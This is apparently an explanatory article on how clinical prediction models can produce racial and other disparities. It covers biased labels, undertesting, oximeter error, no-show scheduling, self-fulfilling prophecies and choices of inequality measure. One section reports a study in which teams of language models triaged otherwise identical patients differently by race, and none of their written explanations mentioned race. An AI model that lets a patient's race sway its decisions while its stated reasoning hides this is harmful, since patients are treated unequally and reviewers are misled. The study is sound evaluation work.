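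Doctors could have corrected the bias when they decided which patients with moderately high scores to enrol, but they made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

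The 84% reduction may overstate the improvement. A count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, and people with poor access to care may have more undiagnosed illness. The researchers also used blood pressure and laboratory results, which help address this problem, but only for patients who had the measurements taken.

A newer audit, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), supports the main finding. It compared cost and health labels using the original study's inputs, and the health label narrowed the racial gap by about half a chronic condition per patient (95% interval 0.35 to 0.58). The model trained on costs also overestimated women's chronic conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which an audit by race alone would have missed. The health-label model did not show this error. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias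 in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) points out that evidence on racial bias is most extensive for Black patients and has gaps for other groups. He also warns that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity.

Labels other than cost can cause similar problems. Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, discuss the Framingham Risk Score, an early heart-risk formula that predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure. The score predicted coronary disease reasonably well in Black patients, but it could understate their overall risk because heart failure was more common among them than in other groups. Similarly, a child protection model trained on removals to foster care predicts whether officials will remove a child, which may differ from whether the child will come to harm.

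Coots and colleagues also describe a model that predicts how many years of life a person would gain from lung cancer screening. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, partly because of differences in income and where they live, and this can lower their predicted gain. More accurate data wouldn't remove the problem, because the difference in life expectancy is real. Someone has to decide whether poverty that shortens a person's life should also lower their priority for screening.

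### When doctors miss the illness

Sometimes the label is for the right disease, but doctors haven't diagnosed everyone who has it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues could measure the effect of missed diagnoses for diabetes because the national survey they used included a blood test for everyone and a question about past diagnoses.

In one study, researchers trained a model to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed a person with diabetes, using age, body mass index, and race and ethnicity. They then compared its scores with a fuller label that also counted people whose blood test showed the disease. The scores were too low for every group, and furthest below the true risk for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. If a Black patient and a white patient had the same score, the Black patient was more likely to have diabetes.

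An auditor who had only doctors' diagnoses could have found the model well calibrated in every group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues think unequal access to care probably explains part of the pattern, because Black patients see primary care doctors less often than white patients with similar health.

Using group membership as an input usually improves a model, but biased labels can also make it worsen the model. In the care programme example, the true risk is 20% in both groups, but the recorded rates are 18% in A and 12% in B. Suppose the records contain nothing else that helps to predict need. A model that uses group membership will predict a risk of 18% for everyone in A and 12% for everyone in B. A model without it will predict 15% for everyone, which is too low but correctly gives both groups the same risk.

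At a threshold of 14%, the model that uses group membership offers the programme to everyone in group A and nobody in group B, while the other model offers it to everyone. Yet an auditor would find the first model perfectly calibrated within each group and the second miscalibrated in both.

Developers may therefore predict need better by leaving some inputs out. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research on models that have to predict costs as a stand-in for need. Removing demographic data and past costs can make these models better at predicting need. This is because, among people with the same current health, such data reflect access to care more than need. Removing them works only if the remaining inputs measure current health well. If doctors have diagnosed fewer of B's illnesses, a list of diagnoses will make B look healthier even when the model doesn't use group membership.

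### When doctors test one group less

Many labels depend on a test. A model that predicts sepsis, for instance, may use laboratory results to decide which past patients had it. Developers often count untested patients as healthy. As *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) writes it, the recorded label is

$$\tilde{y} = y\,t$$

where $y$ is 1 if the patient has the disease and $t$ is 1 if a doctor tested for it. A sick patient whom nobody tested has a label of 0.

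Unequal testing could produce the numbers in the care programme example. If 20% of people in each group have a disease, and doctors test a random 90% of group A and a random 60% of group B, the recorded rates are 18% and 12%.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, call a difference in testing rates between groups *disparate censorship*. Such a difference can be appropriate, because one group may need the test less. They use *undertesting* only when doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. Even then, the labels are still correct if all the untested patients are healthy.

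One study used theory and simulations to examine when undertesting makes a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another. It measured ranking accuracy with the AUC within each group, and with a version that compares sick patients in one group with healthy patients in the other. The simulations included each patient's true health status, which a hospital auditor usually doesn't know.

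If the two groups have the same mix of records, and patients with the same record have the same risk in both groups, undertesting one group causes no gap in ranking, because a model that isn't given a patient's group can't treat the groups differently. But the model's risk estimates can be too low for everyone, and sick patients in the undertested group still go without a diagnosis.

The results changed when one group had a higher overall risk. As doctors tested fewer people in the high-risk group, the gap in AUC grew. When they tested fewer in the low-risk group, the gap stayed at 0.01 or less, even when testing missed nearly all of that group's sick patients. The model could still learn the signs of disease from the high-risk group, because those signs meant the same thing in both groups.

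Gaps also appeared when the signs of disease differed between groups, as heart attack symptoms can between women and men. In that case, the model can't learn the undertested group's signs from the other group. The simulations used an idealised disease that a model with correct labels could identify perfectly, so they show when gaps can arise but not how large they are in hospitals.

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) examined laboratory testing in emergency visits by Black and white adults at two teaching hospitals, in Boston and in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In Boston, white patients had a complete blood count in 69.6% of visits and Black patients in 60.5%. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers matched visits by patients of the same age and sex who had the same main complaint and the same urgency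 score from the triage nurse.

| Test, matched visits in Boston | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin, a sign of heart damage | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The results in Ann Arbor were similar, and Black patients there were also tested for troponin more often. A developer therefore can't assume that undertesting always affects the same group.

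Black patients had about 8% fewer blood cultures than matched white patients. If sick patients had needed every missing test, a label based on cultures would miss somewhat more serious infections among Black patients, but the difference would be far smaller than the one between 90% and 60% in the care programme example. Doctors may also have ordered some unnecessary tests for white patients. But matching may have hidden some undertesting, because triage nurses may underestimate how ill Black patients are. Matching without the triage score gave similar results, but nurses' notes about the main complaint could carry the same bias. The researchers say they couldn't measure the effect on models without knowing patients' true diagnoses.

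### When the outcome is missing

Developers may leave an unknown outcome blank, rather than count it as healthy, and assess the model only on patients whose outcomes they know. This creates the problem of *selective labels*, because past decisions determined which patients have known outcomes.

Suppose doctors scan 400 of 1,000 patients in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B, and find a disease in 10% of those scanned in each group. If all the other patients are healthy, the true rates are 4% and 2%. If all the others have the disease, the rates are 64% and 82%. The range is wider for B because doctors scanned fewer of its patients. If we assume doctors scan the sickest patients first, the rate among unscanned patients is at most 10%, and the ranges shrink to 4–10% and 2–10%.

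Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use ranges like these to compare an existing algorithm with its alternatives. They judge each algorithm by its losses in each of two groups and by the size of a fairness gap between the groups. An algorithm is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no alternative does better on one of these measures without doing worse on another.

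Their most general result uses the share of wrong decisions as the loss and demographic parity as the fairness measure. Missing outcomes affect the loss but not demographic parity, so they consider every possible set of missing outcomes and check whether any would put the existing algorithm on the frontier. The same set has to apply to the existing algorithm and all its alternatives, so an analyst can't assume that an unscanned patient was sick when judging one algorithm and healthy when judging another.

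If no possible set of outcomes puts the algorithm on the frontier, Liu and colleagues can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. So a hospital may be able to show that it should replace an algorithm even when many of its patients have unknown outcomes. If some sets would put the algorithm on the frontier, the hospital can't tell from the data whether the algorithm is on it. Software and applications to real data were still in development in October 2026, so it isn't yet clear how often hospital records would be enough to decide.

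The researchers get a single answer instead of a range if they assume that, among patients with the same record, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to the outcome itself. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of having a known outcome. Each patient with a known outcome can then stand in for similar patients without one. If doctors scan one in five patients with a certain record, each scanned patient counts as five. This method fails if doctors choose whom to scan partly based on something outside the record, such as how unwell the patient looks.

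Hospitals sometimes learn more about patients they would normally know less about when circumstances force a different decision, such as when a full ward leads doctors to send home someone they would otherwise have kept. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026) investigates whether policies that take account of bed capacity can correct bias in readmission models over time, without a randomised experiment. Comparing patients from crowded and less crowded wards would still need care, because those on crowded wards may also get worse treatment before they leave.

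### When the instrument is less accurate for some bodies

A patient can have every test and still get the wrong label if the instrument works less well for her. A pulse oximeter, for example, clips onto a finger and shines light through it to estimate the oxygen in the blood. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device can overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin.

In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with more accurate measurements from arterial blood in patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. When the oximeter showed a seemingly safe oxygen level of 92% to 96%, the true level was dangerously low (below 88%) in about 12% of the comparisons for Black patients and 4% for white patients.

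A model might predict which patients' oxygen will fall below 90%, with later oximeter readings as the label. Suppose two patients have a true level of 88%, but the oximeter reads 88% for one and 92% for the other. The second patient is labeled healthy, so an audit treats the model as correct when it doesn't flag her. If the same device also supplies the model's inputs, its errors make the predictions match the labels more closely, and sensitivity can look excellent in both groups.

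Chang and colleagues note that the mathematics in their 2022 analysis of undertesting also applies to tests that are less sensitive in one group, if $t$ stands for having a test that gives the right answer. Formulas that turn measurements into estimates can also introduce group differences, as some equations for estimating kidney function did by including a race term.

Regulators have concentrated on how manufacturers test pulse oximeters. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2013 guidance recommended a study of at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommended at least 150 participants with a wide range of skin tones. Better devices would improve future records, but developers would still train models on years of readings from the old ones.

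### What can developers and auditors do?

Researchers have proposed many ways to correct biased labels, but *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that these methods depend on simplifying assumptions. Each approach below requires some knowledge about the errors that can't be learned from the records.

The most direct remedy is a better label, such as a blood test instead of a doctor's diagnosis, or chronic conditions instead of costs. The label doesn't have to be perfect to compare groups. Suppose that in both groups, the records in the care programme example showed need for only 60% of the people who had it, and the model still flagged 80% of recorded cases and 30% of unrecorded ones. True sensitivity would be 60% in both groups. The auditor would measure 80%, which is much too high, but would correctly conclude that the groups were equal. This assumes that the label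 misses the same share of need in each group, and that the model is equally good in each group at finding the cases the label misses.

Auditors can test that assumption with a *validation sample*. They randomly select people from each group and measure their health independently of the usual records. The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 people from each group, only about 20 in each would need the programme, which is too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 75% from one of 60%. With 1,000 from each, the 15-point difference would be about three times its standard error.

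Examining only people with no recorded need would be cheaper, but this works only if everyone with a recorded need really has it. The new measurement must also be equally accurate for both groups, so an auditor shouldn't use one pulse oximeter to check another. People who rarely see a doctor may decline an extra examination, and if the sickest people in group B are the least likely to come, the sample will understate the problem.

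Without a validation sample, auditors can still calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest values the data allow. Suppose a survey has shown that the records capture 90% of need in A and 60% in B, but nobody knows how many unrecorded cases the model flags. If it flags none of them, true sensitivity is 72% in A and 48% in B. If it flags all of them, true sensitivity is 82% in A and 88% in B. These bounds require few assumptions beyond the survey's accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so they don't show which group is worse off.

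A *sensitivity analysis* shows how the answer changes as an unknown quantity varies. (It can be used for any measure, not only sensitivity.) Here the unknown quantity is the share of unrecorded cases that the model flags, which the table assumes is the same in both groups.

| Unrecorded cases flagged | True sensitivity in A | True sensitivity in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 52% | 21 points |
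| 30% | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| 50% | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | None |

The model serves group B worse unless it finds unrecorded cases at least as easily as recorded ones. That seems unlikely, since people with unrecorded needs often have sparser records.

The conclusion is weaker if the model can flag a different share of unrecorded cases in each group. If it flags 10% of them in A and 60% in B, true sensitivity is 73% in A and 72% in B. To judge whether such a difference is plausible, an auditor has to find out why the need is missing from the records. If people in B see doctors regularly but doctors overlook this one condition, their records may contain plenty of other signs for the model to use. If they rarely see a doctor, their records give the model little information.

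## How can one prediction have different health effects in different groups?

A model can identify need equally well in two groups and still help one of them more, because a prediction improves health only if someone acts on it. Suppose a model flags 20% of the people in each of two groups for a programme that helps patients manage a chronic illness. In group A, 70% of flagged people take part. In group B only 40% do, perhaps because the sessions are on weekday mornings, when more people in B are at work. Taking part lowers a person's risk of a hospital admission that year by 10 percentage points in both groups.

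| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions per 100 people without the programme | 10 | 14 |
| Share flagged | 20% | 20% |
| Share of flagged people who take part | 70% | 40% |
| Fall in risk for those who take part | 10 points | 10 points |
| Admissions prevented per 100 people | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Admissions per 100 people with the programme | 8.6 | 13.2 |

Both groups gain, but the gap between them grows from 4 to 4.6 admissions per 100 people.

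A group's average gain equals the share of its people whom the model flags, times the share of those who receive the intervention, times the average effect among the recipients:

$$G_a = P(F=1 \mid A=a)\,P(W=1 \mid F=1, A=a)\,E[Y^0 - Y^1 \mid W=1, A=a]$$

Here $F$ is 1 for people the model flags and $W$ is 1 for people who receive the programme. $Y$ counts admissions, so a positive gain means fewer admissions. The gain is the second term of Kasy and Abebe's formula with the sign reversed. Only flagged people can receive the programme, and people who don't receive it add nothing to that term. The identity assumes that the comparison is with no programme at all, that an invitation alone has no effect, and that one person's place in the programme doesn't affect anyone else's health.

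To keep the gap at 4, group B would also need a gain of 1.4. The hospital could achieve this by raising participation in B to 70%, by flagging 35% of B instead of 20%, or by finding a version of the programme that lowers risk by 17.5 points for the people in B who take part. Raising participation to 70% may not produce a gain of exactly 1.4, because the effect is an average over the people who currently take part, and the next people to join may benefit more or less than they do.

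The middle factor depends on how many flagged people clinicians invite and how many of those invited accept. If 40% of flagged people in B take part, clinicians may be inviting 80% of those flagged, with half accepting, or inviting only 50%, with 80% accepting. Evening sessions might help in the first case, but in the second the hospital needs to find out why clinicians aren't inviting half of the flagged people.

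When a programme has limited places, how they are allocated also affects the gap. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, so that 140 flagged people in A and 80 in B want to take part, but the programme has only 110 places. If each group gets places in proportion to its number of volunteers, A gets 70 and B gets 40, and the gap grows to 4.3 per 100. If the hospital takes all 80 volunteers from B first and gives A the other 30 places, the gap shrinks to 3.5. The programme prevents 11 admissions either way, with the same model and flags.

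### The same prediction can help or harm

The same prediction can help or harm patients, depending on how a clinic uses it. Clinics often predict which patients will miss an appointment (a "no-show"). *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the performance of one such model, from the records company Epic Systems, by race and ethnicity, and reports that more than 142 healthcare organisations use it. When a patient's predicted risk is high, a clinic can double-book the appointment or phone the patient.

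Double-booking helps the clinic by reducing the time doctors sit idle. Suppose two patients each have a 40% chance of missing their appointment, independently of each other. If the clinic books both into one slot, the doctor sits idle 16% of the time, compared with 40% if it books only one. Both patients come 36% of the time, and then one has to wait. Two patients who each have a 10% chance of missing the appointment would both come 81% of the time, so a scheduler would rather double-book the first pair.

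The people who have to wait are the model's false positives. It flagged them as likely no-shows, but they kept their appointments.

In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied appointment scheduling using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher predicted risk of missing appointments. The usual scheduling systems minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. They put patients with a high predicted risk of not attending into overbooked slots or the slots just after them, so Black patients in the clinic's data waited about 30% longer than other patients.

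The researchers then kept the same no-show predictions but changed the schedule's objective from minimising everyone's total waiting time to minimising the waiting time of whichever racial group would wait longest. This removed the racial difference with similar overall efficiency. They also tried methods that didn't use race, but none was both fair and efficient.

A clinic can instead use the score to offer help. *Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders* (Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, that tested whether adding live phone calls to automated reminders would help. Between January and September 2022, schedulers called a random selection of adult internal medicine patients whose predicted no-show risk was at least 15%. If a patient mentioned something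 that might stop her from coming, the scheduler could offer transport or a remote appointment.

Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) reported that the live calls improved attendance, especially among Black patients. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the study, said that minority patients were more likely to pick up the phone and less likely to have reliable internet access or use the online patient portal. So the calls had higher uptake in the group that automated reminders reached less well, the opposite of the pattern in the care programme example.

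*Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia. The trial randomised 59,994 patients at high risk of missing an appointment to receive text messages alone or text messages plus an automated call that let them confirm, cancel or reschedule.

| | Texts only | Texts and automated call |
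|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments | 11.3% | 9.6% |
| Completed appointments | 75.9% | 77.8% |

The calls prevented about one missed appointment for every 59 patients in the call group. Completed appointments increased most among Black patients, which narrowed an existing gap. Penn adopted the calls, and the higher completion rates lasted through six months of follow-up covering more than 244,000 high-risk patients.

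The trial's registration, which Syfrah republishes, shows that the system called only patients who hadn't confirmed after two text messages. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is therefore an average over people who got a call and people who didn't need one. If half the group got a call, for example, the effect among them would be 3.4 points. The trial also included only English and Spanish speakers who had agreed to receive text messages, so it can't show whether the calls would help patients who are harder to reach.

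Both trials compared calling high-risk patients with not calling them, so they measured how the calls affect patients the model flags, but not whether the model chooses patients better than another method would. *Personal Phone Calls Lead to Decreased Rates of Missed Appointments* describes a practice for adolescents and young adults that introduced personal calls in February 2017 without using an algorithm to choose whom to call. Over the following year, missed appointments fell from 31.4% to 27.8% among Black patients and from 28.0% to 26.0% among Hispanic patients, with no significant fall among white patients. Other things may have changed at the practice that year, but the result suggests that the calls themselves may account for much of the narrowing of the gap.

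### When does everyone want the same score?

Every patient would prefer a low no-show score at a clinic that double-books, but patients who want lifts and phone calls would prefer a high score at a clinic that offers them. Paulus and Kent call the first kind of prediction "negatively polar" and the second "positively polar". Their negative examples, which include involuntary commitment to hospital and screening families for child abuse, are more serious than a long wait. Their positive examples include organ transplants and places in intensive care.

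For non-polar decisions, such as whether to take a statin, patients only want an accurate score. The same estimate can be used for both polar and non-polar decisions. For example, doctors use estimated kidney function to set the dose of a medicine and to decide who gets priority for a transplant.

Paulus and Kent use the distinction between polar and non-polar decisions to decide when a model should include race. If race helps to predict an outcome, they favour including it for non-polar decisions, because leaving it out makes the predictions worse and often disadvantages minority patients most. For polar decisions, they think using race to predict more efficiently would generally be unethical, as it would be for a bank to use race to predict loan defaults.

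The scheduling study shows that it also matters where race enters the calculation. Adding race to the no-show model could push more Black patients into overbooked slots. Samorani and colleagues instead used race in the scheduling objective, where it protected whichever group would wait longest. Paulus and Kent compare corrections of this second kind to affirmative action and note that there is no agreed formula for how large they should be.

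Non-polar decisions can still widen disparities. If doctors give everyone an accurate estimate of heart risk, but people in one group can't afford statins, the other group gains more, even though patients aren't competing for anything and none would have been better off with a different score.

### High risk does not mean high benefit

Most models predict how likely a bad outcome is, but a hospital with limited places needs to know how much the intervention would change that likelihood. For a person with record $x$, these are

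$$\text{risk} = E[Y^0 \mid X=x], \qquad \text{benefit} = E[Y^0 - Y^1 \mid X=x]$$

Suppose a nurse can call 100 patients. Patients with advanced heart failure have a 60% risk of returning to hospital, and a call lowers it only to 57% because their hearts are failing whatever they do. Patients with milder disease have a 25% risk, and a call lowers it to 15% because many of them are taking their tablets incorrectly. Calling 100 patients with advanced disease would therefore prevent 3 returns, while calling 100 with milder disease would prevent 10. A model that ranked patients perfectly by risk would still put those with advanced disease first, although calling them prevents fewer returns.

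This can also affect disparities. If people in group B tend to reach a doctor late, more of them will have advanced disease. The model will flag a larger share of group B, but each call will help them less, so the treatment may look more generous than it is.

Risk is a good guide to who will benefit most when an intervention lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. If a call prevented a quarter of returns in both sets of patients, it would lower the 60% risk by 15 percentage points and the 25% risk by about 6. Reminders seem to come closer to this pattern. Kavanaugh and colleagues found that automated calls reduced missed appointments most in the quarter of patients at highest risk. *Optimizing Number and Timing of Appointment Reminders (2018)*, a randomised trial at 25 primary care clinics, found that two reminders worked better than one, particularly for high-risk patients.

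This may be because patients miss appointments for different reasons. Before the Penn trial, the hospital surveyed 186 patients who had missed appointments, and the most common explanation, given by 22%, was that they hadn't known about the appointment. A recorded call can solve that problem, but it does less for someone who has no way to get to the clinic, so MetroHealth's offers of transport may matter as much as the reminder.

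Developers usually train risk models on data from patients who were already getting some kind of care, so the models predict what happens under that care rather than what would happen without treatment. If an effective treatment has kept a certain kind of patient well, the model may give such patients low scores, and those scores would be wrong if a hospital then withdrew the treatment.

### How can a harmful prediction come true?

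Hospitals sometimes reserve a treatment for the patients with the best predicted outcomes, because it is scarce or has serious side effects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example involving radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A medical centre wants to treat fewer patients, so it builds a model of six-month survival and treats only those likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so these are the patients it would have helped.

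With invented numbers, suppose 100 patients have each kind of tumour and the centre used to treat all of them.

| Patients alive after six months | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| With radiotherapy | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Without radiotherapy | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Under the old policy | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Under the model's policy | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

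Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months and nobody lives longer. Yet the model now ranks patients more accurately, with an AUC of 0.70 instead of 0.60, because withholding treatment has made the two kinds of patient more different.

The policy also widens a disparity if fast-growing tumours are more common in one group. Suppose 40% of patients in group A have them and 60% in group B. Survival falls from 62% to 54% in A and from 58% to 46% in B, so the gap doubles from 4 points to 8, even though the centre treats patients with the same tumour identically in both groups.

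Van Amsterdam and colleagues define a model as harmful if some group of patients does worse under the new treatment policy based on the model than under the old one, and as self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They analyse a simple setting in which the model divides patients by one yes-or-no characteristic, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. If the new policy treats only the patients with the better predicted outcome, and treatment never harms and sometimes helps, the model will be self-fulfilling. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the model will also harm the patients who lose an effective treatment.

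In this setting, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on what the hospital did before.

| New policy | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

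A helpful model can therefore seem to get worse. Suppose 100 patients have a 40% risk of missing an appointment and another 100 have a 10% risk. If calls halve the risk for the first 100, 20 more people attend, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two sets of patients now have more similar risks. Calls at Penn had a much smaller effect, so the change in AUC there would be hard to notice. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might switch this model off and keep the one that was denying people radiotherapy.

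A calibration check would reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive and only 30% do. But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model would predict 30%, which would be correct under the new policy, and the centre would have even more reason to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for treatment decisions.

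Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and they use more than one characteristic, so the table isn't a reliable monitoring tool. But the same mechanism can operate in more complex settings. Paulus and Kent describe how it could arise in intensive care, where doctors may use predicted mortality to judge whether further treatment is futile. If the model is trained on data from hospitals that give poorer care or withdraw treatment sooner, it will predict more deaths among the kinds of patients those hospitals see. Doctors elsewhere may then withdraw treatment from similar patients earlier, and the next set of records will seem to confirm their decisions.

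### When language models make the decision

Clinicians usually help turn a prediction into a decision, but developers are also building teams of language models that discuss a case and recommend what to do. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether such teams change a patient's triage level, which determines how soon she is seen, when only her stated race changes.

The researchers took 120 cases from emergency department records and wrote versions of each that differed only in the patient's race. Five copies of the same model each read a case and chose a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The copies then discussed the case for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers. The researchers repeated this with five models and four ways of organising the discussion, such as letting every copy read the others' answers or passing answers along a chain.

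In all 20 combinations, the team gave the Black version of a patient more urgent triage on average than the white version. The difference was between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level, equivalent to moving between one patient in 50 and one in 14 up one level. The difference was in the same direction in 57 of 60 repeated runs and exactly zero in the other three.

Accuracy checks didn't reveal the problem. The researchers compared the teams' decisions with the hospital's recorded triage levels for 60 of the cases, and the average error was nearly the same for the Black and white versions. Reading one version at a time didn't reveal it either, because each decision looked reasonable by itself. In one test where the models had to explain their answers, the two versions of a patient received different triage levels in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned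 race.

Wang and colleagues conclude that checking a system's parts can't certify its final decision. For race, though, testing a single model would have worked. When they changed the patient's race, the model's triage level changed in 6% to 11% of cases, and most of those changes made the Black version more urgent. Their result for sex is better evidence that a team of models needs its own test. Single models showed no sex disparity, but teams that communicated through a central model tended to order more scans for men during their discussion, though not in their final decision.

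Telling the final step to be fair, or removing every mention of race from what it read, changed the difference by no more than about 0.02 of a level, because the triage levels the models had already assigned reflected race. Asking each model to correct its own bias made the difference larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from the case before any model read it eliminated the difference by design, with little change in accuracy. But in real records, other details may still indicate a patient's race.

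The racial difference was small compared with the models' ordinary mistakes. Their decisions differed from the recorded ones by an average of 0.7 to 1 level. All five models ran on the researchers' own systems, so the leading commercial models might behave differently.

The study measured triage decisions, not their effects on health. Wang and colleagues argue that a difference in either direction is harmful, since more urgent triage for one group uses staff time that other patients need. The difference is a reason to test such a team further before deploying it, but it could help or harm patients. If nurses currently underestimate how ill Black patients are, slightly more urgent triage might get some of them treatment that would otherwise have come too late, but if nurses judge them correctly, it would mostly make other patients wait longer.

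## Which disparity should be measured?

A programme can narrow a disparity by one measure and widen it by another. Suppose hospital admissions fall from 20 to 12 per 100 people in group A, and from 10 to 5 in group B. The difference between the groups falls from 10 to 7 admissions per 100 people, but the ratio of group A's rate to group B's rises from 2 to 2.4.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
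| Admitted per 100, A and B | 20 and 10 | 12 and 5 |
| Absolute gap | 10 | 7 |
| Ratio of A's rate to B's | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Not admitted per 100, A and B | 80 and 90 | 88 and 95 |
| Ratio of B's rate to A's | 1.13 | 1.08 |

The *absolute gap*, the difference between the two admission rates, falls from 10 to 7. The *relative gap*, here the ratio of the two rates, rises from 2.0 to 2.4. Group A's rate fell by more points than B's (8 against 5) but by a smaller proportion (40% against 50%). If we instead compare the rates of staying out of hospital, the relative gap narrows too. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* therefore advises decision-makers to use the same definition of the health state whenever they compare relative gaps.

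Real data can show the same conflict. The World Health Organization's *Interpreting summary measures of health inequality* reports that births per 1,000 girls and women aged 15 to 19 in Rwanda fell from 43.7 to 35.2 between 2015 and 2019. The difference in rates between the poorest and richest fifths of the population shrank, but the ratio grew. However, *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality*, which compared 16 inequality measures in 92 countries, found more agreement than disagreement.

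When the measures conflict, the choice depends on whether it matters more how many more people in A end up in hospital, which the absolute gap shows, or whether A has had a proportionate share of the progress, which the ratio shows. *How do trends in mortality inequalities by deprivation and education* describes an argument by the epidemiologist Johan Mackenbach and colleagues for counting a smaller absolute gap as a success, because ratios are harder to reduce while everyone's health is improving.

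*Race and Mortality Revisited* denies that the choice of measure is a matter of values. It argues that a useful measure shouldn't change merely because an outcome becomes more or less common for everyone. In its example, lowering a test's pass mark cuts the absolute gap in pass rates from 17 points to 8, although the test-takers know no more than before.

To apply this standard to the admissions example, suppose that frailty follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and that everyone above some cut-off is admitted to hospital. With admission rates of 20% and 10%, the two curves are 0.44 standard deviations apart. With rates of 12% and 5%, they are 0.47 apart, so by this measure the underlying difference between the groups has hardly changed. A hospital may care more that A's excess admissions have fallen from ten to seven per 100 people, and choosing between the two measures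 is still a value judgement.

The choice of measure can also sway readers. In a small study, *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, Harper, King and Young (2013) showed 40 students death rates before and after imaginary health programmes. When the absolute difference fell but the ratio rose, students who had seen only the rates judged that inequality had increased about a third of the time. That share rose to 70% among students who then saw a graph of the ratio, and was 25% among those who then saw a graph of the absolute difference.

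An evaluator who picks the measure after seeing the results can therefore pick one that supports the conclusion they want, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements* warns. In Kasy and Abebe's procedure for auditing algorithms, the auditor chooses the outcome, measure and population before any analysis. WHO generally recommends reporting both absolute and relative gaps. An evaluator who does so should state in advance which one will determine the conclusion if the two conflict.

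### What if a gap closes because someone is worse off?

Neither measure of the gap shows whether anybody's health has improved. Here are three ways a health system could change the admission rates in the example.

| | Admissions per 100 in A | Admissions per 100 in B | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Calls to patients in both groups | 12 | 5 | 7 | 2.4 |
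| Extra help for group A | 11 | 8 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Worse care for group B | 20 | 15 | 5 | 1.3 |

Worse care for B has the lowest ratio of all and a smaller absolute gap than the calls, but it helps nobody. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that methods for making algorithms fair often level down in practice, by lowering performance in the better-served group without raising it in the other.

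The simplest safeguard is to report each group's level beside the gap. Anyone who sees 20 and 15 will notice that B has lost and A has gained nothing. Reporting the levels exposes levelling down, but it doesn't help a health system choose between the calls and the extra help.

One way to choose is *maximin*, a rule that gives priority to the worst-off group. It favours the extra help because A's rate falls to 11 instead of 12. But it would favour that help however much B lost, as long as B didn't become the worse-off group. Here, if the groups are the same size, preventing one more admission in A means three more admissions in B.

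A *welfare function* makes that exchange explicit by adding up everyone's health, with more weight on gains to people who are worse off. The extra help is better only if preventing an admission in A counts for more than three times as much as preventing one in B. Worse care for B always scores lower than no change, because a loss with no gain lowers the total whatever the weights.

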